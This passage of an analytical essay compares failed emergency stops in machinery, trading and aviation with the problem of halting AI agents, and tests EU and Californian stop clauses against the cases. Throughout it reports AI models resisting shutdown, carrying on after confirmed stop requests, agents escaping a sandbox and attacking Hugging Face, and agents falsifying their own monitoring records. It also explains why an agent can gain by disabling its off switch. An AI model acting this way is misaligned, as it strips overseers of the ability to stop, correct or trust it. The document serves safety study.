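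cost of an accident > 10 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 111 × cost of a false stop

A five-second pause in trading does so little harm that it easily passes this test. Hard braking in front of another car might not pass, and pushing an airliner's nose down near the ground would not. For cars and airliners, money is better spent on a more accurate trigger or on giving people more time.

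## Whether these failures predict how hard it is to halt capable AI

Most of the systems in these cases did not recognise that someone was trying to stop them, or react to the attempt. MCAS resumed five seconds after a pilot released the thumb switches, but only because its sensor still read high. A capable AI agent might recognise such an attempt and plan around it.

It is disputed whether accidents with ordinary machinery help predict how hard it will be to halt capable AI. They may be a good guide, because many of the stops failed for organisational reasons that have little to do with the machine. But AI could be harder to stop, because it may resist, or easier, because it is software running on computers that somebody controls.

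### Organisations that failed to stop passive machines

On the Deepwater Horizon, people disagreed about who could order the disconnect, and nobody had tested the valve that the deadman system needed. At Knight Capital, staff did not act on 97 warning emails. The AI incidents of 2026 had similar causes. At OpenAI, for example, nobody stopped the run in response to an alert.

Even a simple stop can fail this way. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders walked past a marked stop button, which anyone may press, for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

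These failures suggest a minimum difficulty for halting capable AI. An organisation that cannot stop a machine that does not resist will probably do no better with one that might. But the failures cannot show how much harder it is to stop a system that can respond to the attempt.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, but mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents. Organisational failure may therefore explain less about agents than about other AI systems. That result is tentative because the language models had to judge whether somebody could have stopped each system.

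### An agent that can reason about its stop

The main theoretical reason to expect more difficulty comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They accept that it is straightforward to program a simple agent to shut down when someone presses a button. The problem starts when an agent is intelligent enough to consider disabling the button or talking its programmers out of pressing it. They call an agent *corrigible* if it

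- tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off,
- does not manipulate or deceive its programmers,
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault, and
- makes sure that programmers can still correct it, and any new systems it builds, as it changes.

An agent can have a reason to resist a stop even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose it expects 10 points if it keeps working and 4 if it shuts down, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the programmers will press the button. If it can give up 1 point from its work to reduce that chance to 10 per cent, doing so raises its expected score.

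leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

interfere: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5

The agent does better by interfering with its shutdown. Its designers could make shutting down worth more, but if they set it at 16 points, the agent would gain by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly. To remove its reason to interfere, they would have to make both outcomes worth about the same.

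That balance is hard to maintain because the value of continuing changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues examined a formula that automatically adjusts the reward for shutting down, and found that an agent using it would not give up even a little reward to make sure that the programs it created also obeyed the button. They concluded that nobody had yet solved the problem.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this reasoning needs further assumptions before it supports fears of an AI that nobody can stop. An agent can have many goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would frustrate many of them. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong, which could give an agent a reason to comply.

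A capable agent might accept being stopped because it respects people's wishes, which is a good reply to the claim that capable agents will inevitably resist. This gives less reassurance that a stop will work when needed, because people most need to stop an agent when training has given it the wrong goals, and then they cannot count on it to respect their wishes either.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how an agent could have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, which includes disabling the switch; propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

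Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

act without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

propose and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A competent person allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the robot never gets the −20. The robot scores 6 points more than it would by switching itself off, its next best choice, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

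The gain depends on how uncertain the robot is and how good the person's decisions are. In the last two columns of the table, the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Chance that the action is good | Act without asking | Wait for a competent person | Wait for a person who errs | Robot's best choice if the person errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | Wait |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | Wait |
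| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | Act without asking |

A robot that is nearly certain gains almost nothing by waiting for a competent person, and loses by waiting for one who makes mistakes. Sometimes it is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent that is wrongly certain would treat a competent engineer the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that an AI must be uncertain to defer to a person whose reasoning is imperfect.

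The result needs several other assumptions:

- **The robot treats a stop as information.** An agent that regards its goal as settled has no reason to do so, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that it would treat a human override as mere interference.
- **The designers describe the person's interests correctly.** Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programming errors can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command.
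- **The person and the robot see the same things.** If they do not, the robot can have new reasons to disable the switch, according to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).
- **The person is the robot's only source of information about what she wants.** Otherwise the robot might disable the switch, learn the answer elsewhere and then decide.
- **Waiting costs nothing.** In the 90 per cent row, even with a competent person, a delay that cost more than 2 points would make it better to act without asking.

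The delay caused by waiting is a particular problem for agents that work much faster than their supervisors. Designers cannot solve it by making an agent as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain agent is of little use. Today's language models also do not choose their actions by calculating payoffs like these, so the game is more useful as a guide to what developers should aim for than as a prediction of how a model will behave.

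### What current models do when told to stop

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of tests, despite an explicit instruction not to. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* that the resistance disappeared in the models they tested once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

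Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the effect, although the reply does not rule out self-preservation. Thorstad adds that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from a single model, and that none of the tasks involved significant harm. This weakens the evidence for self-preservation, but operators would still have a problem, because they may not word their instructions carefully when stopping an agent in a hurry.

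The latest failure rates are lower but not zero. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that could check whether a shutdown request really came from their operator. Across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of the time, and the highest rate for any one model was 11.7 per cent. Some models carried on after confirming that the request was genuine, and wrote that they had work to finish.

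Without a way to check whether a shutdown request was genuine, one model failed to comply 47.5 per cent of the time on one set of tasks. But when the researchers planted 32 fake shutdown requests in the data that agents were reading, that model stopped for none of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. This is again the trade-off between missed stops and nuisance stops, and being able to check requests improves it much as a second sensor does on a tank.

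Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, found a similar pattern in twelve models. Seven mostly obeyed both an instruction to wait, which a user might need to stop them, and an instruction to act against their own payoff, which a user might give to exploit them. Only two could be stopped without being exploitable.

These experiments measure whether a model complies when asked to stop, not whether an operator can end the program from outside, as Summer Yue did with her email agent. A model that ignores one request in 30 is a serious problem if the operator has no other way to stop it, and a much smaller one if the operator can also end the program.

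### Speed, copies and detours

Speed alone does not set AI apart from ordinary automation. An automatic stop can act faster than any agent that has to wait for a language model to produce its next command. It is harder to choose a trigger that detects when an agent is doing something it shouldn't.

Having many copies to stop is a bigger change. Suppose an operator has to separately stop 1,200 copies, about the number of agents on the message board before the Hugging Face attack, and that each stop succeeds or fails independently of the others.

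| Chance that each stop works | Chance that at least one copy keeps running |
|---|---|
| 99% | Over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 70% |
| 99.99% | 11% |

A single switch that cuts off every copy avoids this multiplication, but only if the operator knows where all the copies are. OpenAI found a copy of its research model still running ten days after the July alert. No published account suggests that the model hid it, and a company could lose track of an ordinary program in the same way.

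OpenAI's agents also differed from passive automation because they could find a new route when one was blocked. After OpenAI repaired the server its agents had used to reach the internet, agents in new runs found another way out within two days. The published accounts do not describe this as resistance to being stopped, and the agents seem to have been working on the test. But a stop that blocks only one route fails when agents find another, whatever their purpose.

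### Reasons AI could be easier to stop

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide and restored full access by 1 July. The stop was broader than the order required, like halting all of Knight's trading to stop one router, but it worked.

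In the withdrawal, the company complied and the models did nothing to prevent it. It would not have stopped a model that people had already downloaded and were running themselves. Control can also be split between organizations, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Hugging Face had to stop the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez points out that stopping agents at one point may leave their activity running elsewhere.

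Control over the computers helps only while the operator still has it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, warns against relying on testing an AI system for dangerous abilities and shutting it down if it has them, because a system that wants to preserve itself may already be able to prevent the shutdown by the time anyone detects the danger. Organisations that took weeks to act on an alert about less capable agents would be badly placed to stop such a system in time.

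Suspending an AI model is also usually safer than stopping an aircraft's flight controls, because a program that is not running does nothing. Suspension is riskier when the program controls something physical. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent running heavy machinery on a building site when the shutdown signal arrives. Stopping every machine at once could endanger the people nearby. As companies put agents in charge of more equipment and services, pausing those agents will become less safe.

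Developers can also train agents to accept interruption, which is not possible with an oil well. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how learning from rewards can instead teach an agent to avoid interruption. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is then worth about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

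Orseau and Armstrong propose leaving interruptions out of what the agent learns, so that it behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property because it estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will make the best possible choice afterwards, whether or not it does. Another method, Sarsa, learns from what the agent really does next, including interruptions, so it needs a small change.

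Their guarantee holds in the long run and assumes that the designers specified the right rewards. They also left open whether some learning methods, such as policy search, can have the property. Developers commonly use policy search methods to train language models.

Training for this can also make agents less useful. Thorstad examines a method that teaches agents to have no preference between short and long runs. In a simple game where pressing a button gives the agent time to collect more coins, an agent trained this way presses it only about half the time. The lost usefulness may be acceptable in an agent that could do serious harm, but it gives developers a commercial reason not to use the method.

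Trained behaviour also may not carry over to new situations. A theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) implies that if every goal that fits an agent's training is equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar settings. Thorstad rejects that assumption because current models do apply what they have learned to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is probably right about the assumption, but Biyani and colleagues found that compliance can differ a lot between settings. The model that failed to stop 11.7 per cent of the time on one set of tasks failed only 0.9 per cent of the time on another.

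Finally, software can watch an agent continuously and read every command it issues, whereas the Deepwater Horizon's crew had to infer what was happening far below them from pressures and flows. But unlike an oil well, an agent may be able to tamper with the data used to monitor it. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified entries in their own records. Monitoring is therefore an advantage only if the agent cannot change what the monitor reads.

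### What accident records leave out

Investigators rarely write up stops that worked, so the number of recorded failures is a poor guide to how often stops fail. Two industries that each report ten failed stops in a year could have very different failure rates if one attempted far more stops than the other.

| | Stops needed | Stops that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry A | 20 | 10 | 50% |
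| Industry B | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

The 20 reports alone would not show which industry was safer. Perez's 80 per cent figure has the same limitation, because a collection of harms would not include an AI system that its operator stopped before it did harm.

The unrecorded cases include stops that would have failed if anyone had needed them. The faults in the blowout preventer's control pods could have gone unnoticed for years if the well had stayed under control. Some organisations probably have a broken stop now and will never find out because they will never need it.

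The same problem affects the causes that investigators identify. Knight's staff ignored automated emails, but engineers at firms that have never had such an accident ignore such emails too. To show that ignored alerts, untested devices or unclear authority make a failed stop more likely, researchers would have to compare organisations whose stops failed with similar ones whose stops worked. The German survey of machine guards comes closest, since it compared companies that tolerated bypassing the guards with companies that did not.

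Experiments on AI models count successes as well as failures, so Biyani and colleagues could calculate a failure rate from their 63,000 tests. But the tests had no real consequences, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. AI companies could provide better figures by recording every attempt to stop an agent in normal use, how long it took and whether it worked.

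## What laws that require a stop ask for, tested against the cases

Most of the organisations in these cases had a means of stopping their systems but did not use it in time. Two well-known AI stop clauses, one in EU law and one in a Californian bill that never took effect, mainly require that such a means exist. Older rules for factory machines and trading firms are more specific, and a $444 billion typing mistake at Citigroup in 2022 tested controls of that kind.

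### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing credit and running critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, the overseers must be able to "interrupt the system through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output, and remain aware that people tend to trust automated output too much.

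Several phrases limit the duty. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the measures into the system "when technically feasible", or leave them to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 sets no time limit and does not require an automatic stop. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

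These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the date Article 14 starts to apply to them, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay is the late arrival of the technical standards, where a developer would look for details such as how fast a stop must work. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so a hiring tool that goes on sale in early 2027 may never need a stop button. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

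The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, rule-makers only have to take the Act's requirements "into account" when they write rules for AI safety components.

### California's full shutdown clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant ending the training of the model and the operation of every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. The definition excluded models that other people had downloaded, and the bill did not define "promptly".

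The bill went further than Article 14 on the decision to stop. It required the developer to document in detail the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown, publish a redacted version, make senior staff responsible for following it, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to be able to shut down a customer's models themselves, which would have provided a stop that did not depend on the developer.

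Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their use, according to CalMatters. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also relied on written safety protocols and incident reports.

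### Older rules for machines and trading firms

EU law has long required emergency stops on machines. A 2023 regulation is due to replace the current machinery directive, which dates from 2006, in January 2027 with nearly the same wording. The stop control must be easy to see and quick to reach, and it must end the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. It must work in every operating mode and stay engaged until somebody deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Manufacturers may not use it as a substitute for other safeguards.

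MCAS and Cruise's robotaxi both started again by themselves after a stop, which the machinery rule would not allow after an emergency stop.

The rule exempts hand-held machines, and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures the danger calls for. One example is a heavy flywheel that takes a minute to stop whichever control the operator uses. Its manufacturer still has to protect people in other ways, such as with a guard. The exemption allows for cases where a stop button is useless more plainly than either AI clause does.

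Since 2018, Article 12 of Regulation 2017/589 has required trading firms in the EU to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every exchange they are connected to. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, which Knight's staff could not quickly work out. Other articles require alerts within five seconds of a problem and automatic limits on the price and size of orders, much like those in the US rule that Knight broke. The kill function cancels only unexecuted orders, so it would not have removed the shares Knight had already bought. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU.

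### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. The system therefore prepared to sell 58 million units of a share index, worth about $7,650 each, or $444 billion in total.

Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. They published their findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

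| Time | Event | Value of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 8:56 a.m. | Trader enters the basket | $444 billion |
| 8:56 | Limits that traders cannot override block part of it | $248 billion |
| 8:56 | The trading algorithm's own limits block seven more orders | $7 billion |
| From about 9:01 | The algorithm sells in small portions, and its controls suspend 242 orders | $163 billion |
| 9:10:30 | Trader cancels the 42 orders still running | About $26 billion |
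| | Shares sold before the cancellation | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls blocked or suspended 94 per cent of the basket by value, which is good evidence for having them. But Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader intended. A broad European index fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

The system had also warned the trader with a pop-up that listed 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A second box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

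The people whose job was to watch for errors did not stop the selling either. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts. Its staff were checking news services to find out why prices were falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, and that team did not email about the problem until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

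According to the PRA, the trader found the error at 9:07 while checking a colleague's entry on another screen, and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30 "after several attempts". Noticing the error took about 11 minutes, and cancelling the orders took another three and a half. If the selling ran at an even pace from 9:01, more than a third of it, roughly $500 million, happened in those three and a half minutes. The kill function is meant to be immediate, but neither regulator included it among the breaches.

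The regulators concentrated on Citigroup's limits and monitoring. The London desk had no limit on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. Even a limit of $10 billion, more than 170 times the intended trade, would have blocked the whole basket. Another control suspended an order when the share price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold for that control from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and reset it three days after the error. The PRA also found that the firm tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them. The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018.

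The two fines came to £61.6 million. As at Knight, the rules set only a general requirement for effective controls, and the firm lacked the control it most needed, though it had many others.

### The AI clauses applied to five cases

Article 14 would not directly cover any of the five cases. MCAS, Knight's router and the blowout preventer were not AI systems as the Act defines them, and cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws. OpenAI's runs fall under the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product's release. SB 1047 would probably have covered OpenAI's research model. The table applies the wording as if it covered all five cases, and shows whether compliance would have changed the outcome.

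| Clause | Knight | Tempe | 737 MAX | Deepwater Horizon | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14: a stop button or similar | Perhaps | No | No | No | No |
| Article 14: halt in a safe state | No | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| Article 14: understand and monitor the system | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Article 26: suspend a risky system | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably |
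| SB 1047: capability for a prompt full shutdown | Perhaps | No | No | No | No |
| SB 1047: written conditions for a shutdown | Probably | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |

A stop button would have made little difference in these cases, because most of the operators already had a way to stop. Uber's operator had a red knob, a brake pedal and a steering wheel. The 737 MAX had cutout switches, the Deepwater Horizon had an emergency disconnect, and OpenAI could end its runs. Only Knight may have lacked a quick way to stop, though accounts conflict.

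The words "in a safe state" are more useful. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the cutout switches left the aircraft out of balance and hard to rebalance. An inspector could have rejected that design by reading the phrase strictly, or accepted it by reading the phrase loosely, since Boeing expected pilots to restore the balance before using the switches.

The duty to help overseers understand the system would have required Boeing to tell pilots about MCAS, which might have saved Lion Air 610. But the Ethiopian crew did receive a description, and it was not enough. The duty to make overseers aware of over-reliance would probably not have helped in Tempe, because Uber's operator already knew she was not allowed to use her phone. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports the related objection that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often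 unclear how a model reached its result.

Article 26's duty to suspend a risky system comes closest to what was missing at OpenAI. Given what OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June, such a duty would have made it hard for them to advise carrying on. It might also have led airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX in the 132 days between the crashes, but the FAA had told them a revised procedure was an adequate remedy.

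SB 1047's capability clause would in effect have required OpenAI to track every copy of its research model, which it failed to do in July. But the clause would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not tried to shut the model down before the attack. The clause for computing clusters would not have helped either, since a cluster's operator would have had no reason to act on an alert that only OpenAI could see.

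Written conditions for a shutdown might have changed the decisions of 27 June and 7 July if OpenAI had listed unauthorised coordination as one of the conditions. But developers would have written their own conditions, and a *full* shutdown is so drastic that they would probably have set a high threshold. In June, OpenAI needed to end one test and hold back new runs. A law that provides only for stopping everything leaves developers with the same dilemma that Knight's engineers faced.

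SB 1047's reporting rule could have mattered more than its shutdown clauses. It required developers to report certain safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. If the June alert had counted as one, OpenAI's report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the first breach of Hugging Face. But an incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties, $500 million in damage or a similar harm, and OpenAI could have argued that the alert did not.

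### Automatic triggers

No clause in the table would have saved the pedestrian in Tempe once the car had only a second left. The wording that fits her case, and Knight's, is a duty to stop without a human decision:

> If harm can develop faster than ordinary operators respond in realistic tests, the system must stop automatically when a measured quantity passes a preset limit.

A firm could comply with the law by setting a limit so high that it is never triggered. Citigroup's limit of $2 billion for each share in a basket was this kind of limit, and the firm later cut it to $250 million. If the law set the figure, the figure would often be wrong. A 5 per cent limit on price movements suited May 2022 but may have stopped many legitimate orders in March 2020. Regulators could instead require firms to record how often each limit is triggered and to review any that are triggered constantly or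 never.

For AI agents, the harder problem is finding something to measure. Some things are easy to measure, such as how many files an agent has deleted or whether a run that should be offline has made an outside connection. A limit of 50 deletions would have interrupted Summer Yue's agent early, but a user with 600 emails to clear would have to approve 11 restarts and might soon approve them without looking. A trigger can also cause harm, as MCAS did, so the duty should apply only where a false stop is much less dangerous than a missed one.

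### Authority to stop

OpenAI's on-call staff, Knight's engineers and the Deepwater Horizon's crew all lacked a clear instruction about who should stop the system and when. A law could require one:

> The operator must name people on duty who may stop the system without approval. They must stop it if nobody can explain a serious alert within a stated time.

Unexplained alerts are common and most are harmless, so this rule would cause many unnecessary stops. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage each stop does. If disconnecting Knight's router for ten minutes had cost $200,000 in lost business, the firm's $460 million loss would have equaled the cost of 2,300 such stops. A hospital or power company that relies on an AI system could tolerate far fewer. The time limit might also encourage staff to accept the first plausible explanation. Naming people also does not guarantee that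 they are paying attention. Citigroup had formally assigned its monitoring to a desk that then did nothing.

### Drills

Neither AI clause explicitly requires anyone to practise a stop. A suitable rule would cover the whole sequence:

> At least once a year, and after any major change, the operator must carry out a stop from first alert to safe state, test each backup separately, and record the time taken.

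On the Deepwater Horizon, testing each control pod could have revealed the drained battery and the miswired valve. At Citigroup, sending a trial order for an absurd amount through all the systems in a test environment could have revealed the missing limit.

Some drills are expensive or dangerous. Cutting drill pipe damages the ram, and switching off an AI model that other businesses depend on could cause the disruption that SB 1047 would have required developers to consider. For many online services the interruption would be small, since four ten-minute stops a year take up less than 0.01 per cent of the time. But a rule requiring drills for "any major change" could mean one every week at a company that updates its software constantly. People also perform better in drills because they expect them, as the stall experiment with airline pilots showed, so an operator should treat the recorded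 time as a minimum.

### Bypasses and loosened limits

A stop that works on the day of the drill may be disabled a month later. Article 14 has no rule on this, and the following would fill the gap:

> Anyone who disables a stop or loosens its limit must record the reason, get a second person's approval and set a date when the original setting returns.

Under this rule, the threshold that Citigroup raised in March 2020 would have come up for review long before May 2022. The PRA found that some of the firm's traders changed another limit 985 times in about a year without the approval company policy required, so a written rule would also need software to enforce it.

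More paperwork can make people hide a bypass instead of recording it, and it does nothing about the reason for the bypass. In the German survey, bypassing was common even at companies with strict managers. A limit that returns to its old setting during a crisis may cause a burst of nuisance stops, so staff would need a way to postpone the change. The rule makes little sense for a lone developer who turns off a coding agent's permission prompts, because there is no second person to ask.

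### A defined safe state

"Safe state" does most of the work in Article 14's stop clause, but the article does not define it. A more exact duty would be:

> The provider must state what condition a stop leaves the system in at each stage of use, and show that the people who take over can control it from there.

Boeing would have had to test whether ordinary crews could trim the aircraft by hand at high speed after using the cutout switches. Cruise would have had to consider a stop with a person under the car. The same question arises for an AI agent whenever a stop can interrupt a task halfway, for example after the agent has withdrawn money from one account but before depositing it in another. Banks' databases already handle this by completing both steps or undoing both.

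Some systems have no safe state, and a strict rule would either ban them or encourage providers to claim a safe state that doesn't exist. The machinery exemption lets a manufacturer leave out a stop that would not reduce the risk, as long as it protects people by other means. A similar exemption for AI would be easier to abuse. Whether a button stops a flywheel sooner can be measured, but an AI company could argue that a shutdown would harm its customers, and the company itself would be the main source of evidence for that claim. An independent assessor would have to check it, which would add cost and delay even for companies with a good case.
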